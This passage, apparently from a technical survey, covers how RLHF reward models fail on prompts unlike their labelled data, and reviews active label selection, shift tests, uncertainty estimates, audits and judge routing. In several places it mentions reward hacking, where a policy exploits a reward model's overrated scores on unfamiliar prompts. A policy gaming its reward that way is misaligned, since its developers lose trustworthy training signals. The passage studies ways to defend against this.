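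The loop begins with a frozen language model that converts every prompt, and every prompt with its answer, into a list of features. This step happens once. An ensemble of small networks then trains on the labels collected so far, taking the features as input, and each unlabelled comparison gets its disagreement score $U$. BAL-PM adds a bonus for prompts in thinly sampled regions, giving a total score of

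$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \lambda\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big].$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The weight $\lambda$ balances disagreement against spread. The method selects the comparison with the highest total, adds one to $n(x)$ for every prompt near it, and repeats until the batch is full. Annotators label the batch, the ensemble trains from fresh weights on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

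Updating $n(x)$ after each pick prevents redundant batches. BALD scores each comparison independently, so it tends to pick several comparisons on the same confusing post for one batch. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, while nearly all of BAL-PM's were until it began to exhaust the pool.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences on new Reddit posts equally well, as measured by the average log-probability it gave to the human choices. BALD did no better than random. The reduction was about the same when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. On summaries of news articles, which the labelled data did not cover, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random selection, and BALD also did somewhat better than random. The news test is more relevant to prompt shift, and it suggests that a varied labelled set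 matters more when the target prompts are unfamiliar. But it is one test with 2,284 comparisons, and both the prompts and the summaries differed from the labelled data. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting preference model.

The bonus for spread doesn't distinguish rare but sensible requests from nonsense, since any isolated prompt has a large $D(x)$. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM may favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature space. The bonus also spreads labels over the candidate pool, so it helps with the RL prompts only to the extent that the pool resembles them. A developer could use the RL prompts themselves as the pool.

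### Label savings against random selection

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used active selection with DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round they drew several thousand prompts at random, had the current policy write two answers to each, and sent 128 pairs to GPT-4 for labelling. One selection rule ranked prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers. Another, preference certainty, ranked pairs by the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards and chose the pairs with the largest gaps, whereas uncertainty sampling would choose the smallest. The reasoning is that the policy learns most from confident predictions that turn out to be wrong, because DPO makes its biggest updates on those pairs.

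When completing film reviews, the policy trained with both rules together won 89% of comparisons against the original model after 512 labels, while random selection reached 88% after 768. On Reddit summaries, preference certainty gave a 60% win rate against human-written summaries after 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. Entropy, the only rule that uses just the prompt, was about as good as random selection on both tasks. No rule helped with the first 128 labels, because the policy had not yet learned anything about the labeller's preferences that could guide the choice.

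*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that random sampling of prompts can fail. In its construction, all but one of $N$ prompts depend on the same feature, and the remaining one depends partly on another. With far fewer than $N$ labels, a random sample will probably miss that one, and the reward model then learns to rank that prompt's answers in the wrong order. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, this happens at least 90% of the time.

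The proof measures failure by the worst prompt. In that example, the policy loses 6.9 points of reward on the odd prompt, but if RL draws all 1,000 prompts equally often, the average loss is 0.007 points. Prompt shift would make the failure serious. If the odd prompt stood for a category that is rare in the pool but makes up 40% of the RL prompts, the average loss would be 2.8 points.

Das and colleagues' method, APO, selects the prompt and pair of answers whose score gap has the greatest variance. They tested it with GPT-2 on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the labels. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained by PPO with a reward model that used 10% of the pool, chosen by APO, won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the best random-selection reward model, which used 40%. The task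 is unusually easy for active selection, because a single property of the text determines every label.

A second test used dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both methods used 2,000 labels, and APO again won 60% of comparisons. Das and colleagues had filled most of the candidate pool with pairs that were hard to separate, to highlight the value of selection, so random sampling might have done better on a natural pool. The same public reward model supplied the labels and judged the policies.

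Shen and colleagues compared eight acquisition rules on HH-RLHF prompts, with a public reward model standing in for annotators. In each round, a rule chose between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 possible comparisons drawn from 500 random prompts. Reward models trained on the comparisons chosen by D-optimal design ranked answers to new prompts most accurately, and this rule was also the most stable across three language models. It worked better in small batches with frequent retraining, which is practical when the reward model is a small network on fixed features and takes minutes to train. Letting annotators compare answers to different prompts made every rule more efficient. Such comparisons can determine the constant $c(x)$, which the policy does not need, but they also improved the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

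More recent work starts from stronger models and finds smaller or narrower gains. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answer each prompt, an ensemble estimates the quality of every answer, and a selection rule picks two answers for a language-model judge to compare. Every prompt gets a label, and the paper leaves choosing prompts to future work. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original set.

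The rule for choosing pairs also mattered. A reward model trained on random pairs scored 56.8% on RewardBench 2. Picking the most uncertain pair gave 58.7%, a difference within the noise, and picking the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality gave 62.9%. Trying to pick the two best answers gave only 51.4%, because this repeatedly paired strong answers with each other. These results fit the calculation above, in which a fairly clear winner is more informative than a tie.

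In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule like the one Muldrew and colleagues used, choosing prompts by entropy and then response pairs by implicit reward gap. They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, using judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. With the same number of labels, active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random selection, and in some settings it did worse. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

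Active selection did prevent some failures. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts, some runs with random selection collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, while runs with active selection stayed level. The gap was far smaller for stronger base models. Oh and colleagues attribute the overall result to good pretraining and the variety already in the policy's answers. They tested only one active method, which trains no reward model, so its failure is weak evidence about D-optimal design or BAL-PM. The twentyfold overhead is in computing time, which would matter less if each label required an hour of a specialist's work.

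| Study | What the rule chooses | What the labels trained | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Prompts and answer pairs | Policy (DPO) | Same source as the pool |
| Melo and colleagues | Prompts and answer pairs | Preference model | Same source, and news articles |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts and answer pairs | Reward model, then policy (PPO) | Same source as the pool |
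| Shen and colleagues | Comparisons from 500 random prompts | Reward model | Same source as the pool |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Answer pairs only | Reward model and, separately, policy (DPO) | Public benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and answer pairs | Policy (DPO) | Same collections, and public benchmarks |

None of these experiments chose labels for a separate, known set of RL prompts. In most of them, the pool and the test prompts came from one source, so random selection already produced the right mix. In terms of the first table, random selection started at 3.00 rather than 9.63, and the active rules could only improve on that. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the gain from moving labels to uncovered prompts. A developer can get that gain by sampling at random from the RL prompts.

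### Collecting labels during training

A developer can also collect labels throughout training, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators compared answers from recent versions of the model in weekly batches, and Meta retrained the reward model before training the next version of the policy. This was mainly to keep up with response shift, but because the annotators wrote their own prompts, each batch could also bring in new kinds of request.

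Oh and colleagues recently ran a small-scale version in which collection is continuous. At every step, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, a judge labels selected pairs, and the policy trains on them immediately. A language model can label at that speed, whereas human annotators usually need to work in batches.

If the RL prompts stay fixed, one well-allocated round of collection is enough to address prompt shift, and later rounds are needed only because the answers change. The target matrix $M$ changes with the answers, so a developer using the target-aware criterion should re-estimate it before each round. If the developer adds RL prompts or users start asking for new things, the category shares $\rho_k$ change too, and the developer must recompute the allocation.

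Active selection makes the labels harder to use afterwards. The labelled prompts do not follow any natural distribution, so a test set split off from them overrepresents whatever the selection rule favoured. Some statistical guarantees also fail. The main algorithm in Zhao and Jun's paper ends by having annotators relabel all the selected comparisons, because its confidence bound does not hold for labels that influenced which comparisons were selected next.

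### When the uncertainty estimates are wrong

Every rule above except random selection relies on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is least reliable on unfamiliar prompts. In most of these methods, the ensemble members are small networks that share one frozen language model. If the shared features do not capture a gap in a proof, every member may score the flawed proof higher because it looks rigorous. The members then agree, so $U$ is near zero and the rule skips the comparisons that would correct the error. Shen and colleagues note that their method also depends on informative features. Reward models that ignore the prompt cause a similar problem, because an unfamiliar prompt does not lower their confidence.

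Drawing part of the budget at random from the RL prompts protects against such mistakes. If a share $\alpha$ of the labelled prompts comes from that random draw, then $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\ge\alpha\,\rho(x)$ for every prompt, whatever the acquisition rule does with the rest. The density ratio can never exceed $1/\alpha$, and

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\right]} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

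If half the labels are drawn at random from the RL prompts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is at most 1.41, compared with 1.92 for the old labelled mix and infinity for a set that omits a category. The developer can also hold some of the randomly drawn comparisons out of training and use them as an unbiased test of the reward model on the RL prompts.

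## Detecting uncovered prompts and responding to them

Before RL begins, a developer can check whether the RL prompts differ as a set from the labelled ones, whether a particular prompt is unlike anything in the labelled set, and whether the reward model ranks answers to it wrongly. Each problem can occur without the next. In the three-category example, mathematics makes up 5% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the RL prompts, so the sets differ. But if each category contains the same kinds of prompt in both sets, no individual RL prompt is unfamiliar. A French prompt is unlike anything in an English-only labelled set, yet translating the prompts lowered the accuracy of the reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested by only two points. Reward models also make errors on familiar prompts, where they rank about a quarter of answer pairs wrongly.

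The first two checks need no preference labels. Labels are the only reliable way to settle whether the reward model is wrong.

### Testing whether two prompt sets differ

Classifiers that estimate density ratios can also test whether the two sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommend training the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each set and measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on $n$ held-out examples is roughly normal, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the developer can calculate the probability of an accuracy at least as high as the one observed.

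The test works on text. With 138 to 394 test examples, a small neural network could tell apart conference papers on different machine-learning topics in essentially every trial. But with very large samples, the test also detects differences too small to matter. At the 5% significance level, accuracy has to exceed 52.6% with 1,000 test prompts but only 50.3% with 100,000.

Suppose 2% of the RL prompts end with a stray line break and none of the labelled prompts do. The best classifier assigns those prompts to the RL set and all others to the labelled set, and is right 51% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power gives the chance of detecting this difference.

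| Test prompts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 64% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

The line break doesn't affect which answer is better. If the 2% were instead requests for proofs, absent from the labelled set, the classifier's accuracy and every number in the table would be the same. A large sample would cause a false alarm over the line breaks, and a sample of 1,000 would probably miss the requests for proofs. The developer therefore has to read the prompts that the classifier most confidently assigns to the RL set to see how the two sets differ.

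Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests for a difference without training a classifier. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two prompts are, and compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}[k(x,\tilde x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde x\sim\rho}[k(x,\tilde x)]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}},\,\tilde x\sim\rho}[k(x,\tilde x)].$$

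The kernel usually falls smoothly with the distance between two embeddings. If it is 1 for prompts in the same category and 0 otherwise, the three-category example gives $0.555+0.340-2(0.305)=0.285$. To test whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the developer pools the prompts, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates MMD. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original value.

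MMD can be small even when coverage is poor. If the labelled set is 70% chat and 30% code, and the RL set is 68% chat, 30% code and 2% mathematics, MMD² is only 0.0008, but $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is infinite. This is because MMD depends on the absolute change in each category's share, while the coverage coefficient depends on the ratio of the RL share to the labelled share.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests for distribution shift on image data. The best test ran both sets of images through a classifier already trained for the task and compared its outputs. The equivalent for prompts would be to compare the reward model's internal representations of the two sets. These may leave out harmless details such as stray line breaks, but they may also leave out gaps in a proof, in which case the test would miss a harmful shift. The tests in the paper also flagged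 a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even though ordinary classifiers are over 99% accurate on it.

No test on prompts alone can detect a labelling-rule shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) has separate tests for a change in the inputs and a change in the labels given the inputs, and the test for the latter needs labels from both data sets. A developer can run a simple version by having current annotators relabel some of the old comparisons. If they disagree with the old labels more often than with one another, the rule has probably changed.

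A developer who keeps adding users' latest requests to the RL prompts has to repeat the test, and weekly tests at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year. Each week also brings a limited number of new prompts, so density-ratio estimates based only on recent data are noisy, but including older data biases them if the prompts have changed. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this tradeoff by combining the results of several estimators that look back over different lengths of time.

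### Scoring how unfamiliar a prompt is

To score a single prompt, a developer can measure its distance from the labelled prompts in an embedding space. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the labelled prompts vary in each direction:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top V^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $h$ is the prompt's embedding, and $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and covariance of the labelled embeddings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that the method is sensitive to how well one estimates the covariance and assumes that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose instead that the embedding is a single number and the labelled prompts form two equal clusters, with chat centred on −3 and code on +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A prompt at 0 resembles neither, but it sits exactly at the overall mean and has a distance of zero, while a typical chat prompt has a distance of about 0.95. Measuring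 the distance to the nearest labelled prompts, as BAL-PM does, avoids this problem.

The kind of shift a distance measure detects also depends on the text being embedded. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for reward hacking by measuring the Mahalanobis distance of answers from the fine-tuned model's answers in a reward model's representation space. This measures response shift, so to detect prompt shift the developer would have to embed the prompt without an answer.

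Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure a reward model's epistemic uncertainty more directly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested it on preferences between summaries. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from one pretrained model, giving each member a new final layer and a random half of the comparisons. They generated the training labels from another reward model and treated its probabilities as correct, so that they could measure the true error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error rank. At a correlation of 0.36, if disagreement and error were jointly normal, the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would include only about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors.

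Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, but the members of more recent ensembles often share even more of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring heads to a single 2-billion-parameter Gemma network, which saves computation but leaves all ten dependent on the same features.

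*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating reward uncertainty: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned networks, random dropout in a DPO policy, and a Bayesian estimate for a linear head. It trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that kept the network frozen did much better when that network was already a reward model. Gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. The study did not use the estimates in RL.

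Disagreement about single scores can also be meaningless. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Their scores differ by five points on each answer, but both models prefer the first answer by one point, because only the undetermined constant $c(x)$ differs. *RewardUQ* handles this by penalizing scores far from zero during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that uncertainty about a single Bradley–Terry score is not well defined, and they instead estimate uncertainty about the difference between two answers' scores.

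### Detection from the reward scores alone

LeVine and colleagues wanted a detector that needed only the reward model's outputs, since developers do not always release the training data. They adapted the energy score from classification, where a network's outputs tend to be larger for inputs that resemble its training examples. With two answers, the score is

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}\big),$$

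and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. They tested it on their translated summaries. In the table, the area under the curve is the chance that a shifted example gets a higher energy than a normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal examples flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the shifted ones.

| Translated part | Area under the curve | False alarms at 95% detection |
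|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Answers only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The result for prompts is poor, given that a language-identification program would rarely miss a change from English to French. If 100 of 1,000 RL prompts were translated, the threshold would flag 95 of them along with about 640 of the 900 normal ones. Translated prompts would make up 13% of those flagged, compared with 10% of all prompts. Detection improved when LeVine and colleagues replaced more of the words at random, and the energy score did better than the reward model's confidence.

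An energy score built from rewards is also doubtful in theory. Adding 5 to both rewards lowers the energy by 5, so the score depends on the undetermined constant $c(x)$, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss makes $c(x)$ higher for familiar prompts. A familiar prompt can also look unfamiliar because both of its answers are bad, which gives them low rewards and the prompt a high energy. If the reward model overrates the answers to an unfamiliar prompt, the energy is low and the prompt looks familiar, although such prompts are the most likely to lead to reward hacking.

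### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer could try to estimate the reward model's accuracy on the RL prompts from its average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is well calibrated. LeVine and colleagues' figures show how this can fail. If their reward model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84.2% when both prompts and answers were translated. Subtracting the 14.5 points of overconfidence measured in English gives an estimated accuracy of 69.7%, but the true accuracy was 64.4%. When only the prompts were translated, the same method gives 66.6%, nearly four points too low.

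Other models share this weakness. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration and confidence-based accuracy estimates both get worse under distribution shift, although they tend to degrade less in larger models. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) surveys other ways to estimate accuracy, such as reweighting old labelled examples by the density ratio, or simulating many shifts and training a second model to predict accuracy from them. Most of these methods assume that the labelling rule has not changed. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) uses data sets with known accuracy to learn to predict accuracy from measures of shift, and adapts to each new model with a small labelled set. Its predictions are trustworthy only if the new shift resembles the earlier ones.

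An outside model can provide a partly independent check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates from a model's own outputs inherit its biases, and combines those outputs with a foundation model's predictions to make substitute labels. For a reward model, the developer could measure agreement with a language-model judge. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the reward model's. If the two agree on 62% of pairs, the reward model's accuracy $a$ satisfies $0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.62$, so it is 70%. But their errors may not be independent, because both may prefer long or confident answers. If a reward model with 70% accuracy made every mistake that the judge makes, they would agree on 90% of pairs, and the same equation would give an accuracy of about 117%, which is impossible.

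Correcting a reward model's confidence also requires new labels. Park and colleagues recalibrated their process reward models with the same kind of repeated completions they used to test them. A program can check those completions for math problems, but not for open-ended requests.

### Auditing a random sample

The direct way to measure accuracy on the RL prompts is to label some of them. The developer draws prompts at random, has the policy write two answers to each, and asks annotators which is better without showing them the scores. The share of pairs that the reward model ranks the same way estimates its accuracy. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

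$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{400}}\approx 2.3\text{ points},$$

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±4.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. An audit of 100 has a margin of ±9 points, which is enough to distinguish a working reward model from random guessing but not to detect a loss of five points.

Results for a single category are less precise. If mathematics makes up 40% of the sample, its 160 comparisons give a margin of ±7 points, while a category with a 2% share would have only about eight comparisons. The developer can label more prompts from rare categories, then weight the results to match each category's share of the RL prompts. Labeling one pair for each of 400 prompts also gives a more precise estimate than labeling four pairs for each of 100, because the reward model's errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. If their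 correlation were 0.3, the second plan would be equivalent to only about 210 independent comparisons, with a margin of ±6.2 points.

This kind of audit measures the combined effect of new prompts and new answers. To isolate the effect of the prompts, the developer can run a second audit on the labelled prompts, with the same policy writing the answers and the same annotators following the same instructions. The difference between two audits of 400 each has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The comparison is still imperfect, because answers to one set of prompts may be harder to tell apart, and noisy labels make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

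Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that a classifier most confidently assigns to the target set. This can expose a serious problem with fewer labels, but the sample is deliberately unusual, so it can't be used to estimate average accuracy. Audit labels can also be used to train a small model that predicts where the reward model is right. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such an audit model for classifiers. The audit model can be simple when reliability depends on one feature, such as whether a prompt asks for a proof.

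A language-model judge can make a larger audit affordable if the developer corrects for its errors. Suppose the judge approves 95% of the reward model's correct choices and 30% of its wrong ones. If the judge approves 69% of all choices, the true accuracy $a$ satisfies $0.95a+0.30(1-a)=0.69$, which gives 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that a correction of this kind stayed unbiased in simulations when the true accuracy differed between the calibration data and the test data, whereas most other estimators did not. The correction requires the judge's two error rates to stay the same. The new prompts may be harder for the judge as well as the reward model, so people should label some of the RL prompts to measure those rates.

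### Dropping prompts or shrinking their rewards

Dropping the flagged prompts prevents the policy from learning directly from bad scores on them. But the policy then gets no practice on those requests, and the developer may have added the prompts to provide that practice. Updates from the remaining prompts can still change the policy's answers to such requests, and no reward then corrects them if they get worse. False alarms would also remove many normal prompts, about 71% of them if the developer set the energy score's threshold to detect 95% of uncovered prompts.

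A gentler response is to keep the prompt but weaken its influence. Under GRPO, the developer has to do this by scaling the advantages after any division by the standard deviation, or by penalizing some answers more than others. Subtracting the same penalty from every answer's score has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 also has no effect if GRPO then divides by their standard deviation.

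Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty for each answer. If the reward is uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, their pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\approx\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The approximation is exact when the scores are normally distributed. A large $\beta$ gives the ensemble's mean score, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives its lowest score. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, an answer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.575, while one with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.675, so the second answer ranks higher despite its lower mean.

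The approximation can penalize disagreement too heavily. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the exact formula gives 0.16 at $\beta=0.1$, while the approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues also warn that the variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%, and that the penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. Errors that all the members share receive almost no penalty, while a good but unusual answer loses reward if the members disagree on it. The paper is theoretical and does not test any policy.

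Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adjust the advantages instead. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a range for each score. They treat the width of the range as noise, with variance $v_i$ for answer $i$, and subtract the average noise from the group's variance to estimate how much of it reflects real quality, $q^2$. The new advantage is

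$$\tilde A_i=\frac{q^2}{q^2+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{q}.$$

If all the answers to a prompt are equally uncertain, this adjustment multiplies the usual GRPO advantages by the square root of the share of score variance that reflects quality. A prompt with 90% of its score variance due to noise keeps about 32% of its normal influence, so unreliable scores no longer produce full-sized updates.

The method can still discourage good answers. In Pan and colleagues' example, a verbose answer scores 20, a good one scores 8 and the group's mean is 9. The weighting nearly removes the update for the verbose answer, but the formula still uses the original mean, so the good answer has a negative advantage. The reported experiments test prediction on stored answers. For the half of the test examples that the method rated most certain, the reward model explained 54% of the variation in HelpSteer ratings,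 compared with 36% for a random half and 53% for the best competing method. The guarantee for the predicted ranges relies on held-out data that match the training distribution, so it does not hold for a new kind of prompt.

### Requesting labels or calling a stronger judge

Shrinking rewards limits the damage from a poor reward model without improving it. Sending flagged prompts to annotators can improve it, but the developer must pay for the labels, retrain the reward model and delay RL on those prompts. If the annotators cannot judge the answers, the delay achieves little. The developer can train on the covered prompts in the meantime, although the policy will have changed by the time the labels arrive.

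When the reward model is uncertain, Xu and colleagues immediately replace its judgment with that of a stronger judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 preference pairs to compare two answers at a time. Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each comparison an uncertainty that grows with the comparison's distance from the training data. Comparisons whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025, which decides whether one answer is better or the two are tied. The table compares this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The times shown are for selection by uncertainty.

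| Test | Sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
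| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Routing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the judge's possible gain on RewardBench with 42.5% of the calls and about 55% of the time needed to judge every pair. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing for the time spent. On RM-Bench, most of the improvement came from mathematics and code, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 59.5% to 83.5% when the judge decided 44.1% of all pairs. On RewardBench's ordinary chat, the judge alone was no better than the reward model.

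Xu and colleagues also trained policies on about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which came from a different collection than the preference labels. Without the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.5% to 28.1%. It reached 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs were sent to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random. The differences are small, and on another benchmark, MT-Bench, the best run with random selection equalled the best run with uncertainty-based selection. A more accurate judge could widen the gap between the two selection methods.

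Routing prompts to a judge takes computing time, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with group size, from six pairs for four answers to 120 for sixteen. The developer also loses some control over whose preferences the policy learns. The judge applies its own standard, so routing can introduce a labelling-rule shift on exactly the prompts that have no human labels. Its verdicts may also count for more than the reward model's. Xu and colleagues convert each verdict into a score gap by assigning it a probability near 0 or 1, and a probability of 99% would correspond to a gap of 4.6 points.

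Routing also misses the reward model's confident mistakes. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was 44.9% accurate. Sending 44.1% of all the benchmark's pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but sending every pair raised it to 78.9%. Many of the remaining errors were on pairs that were not sent to the judge because their uncertainty was below the threshold.
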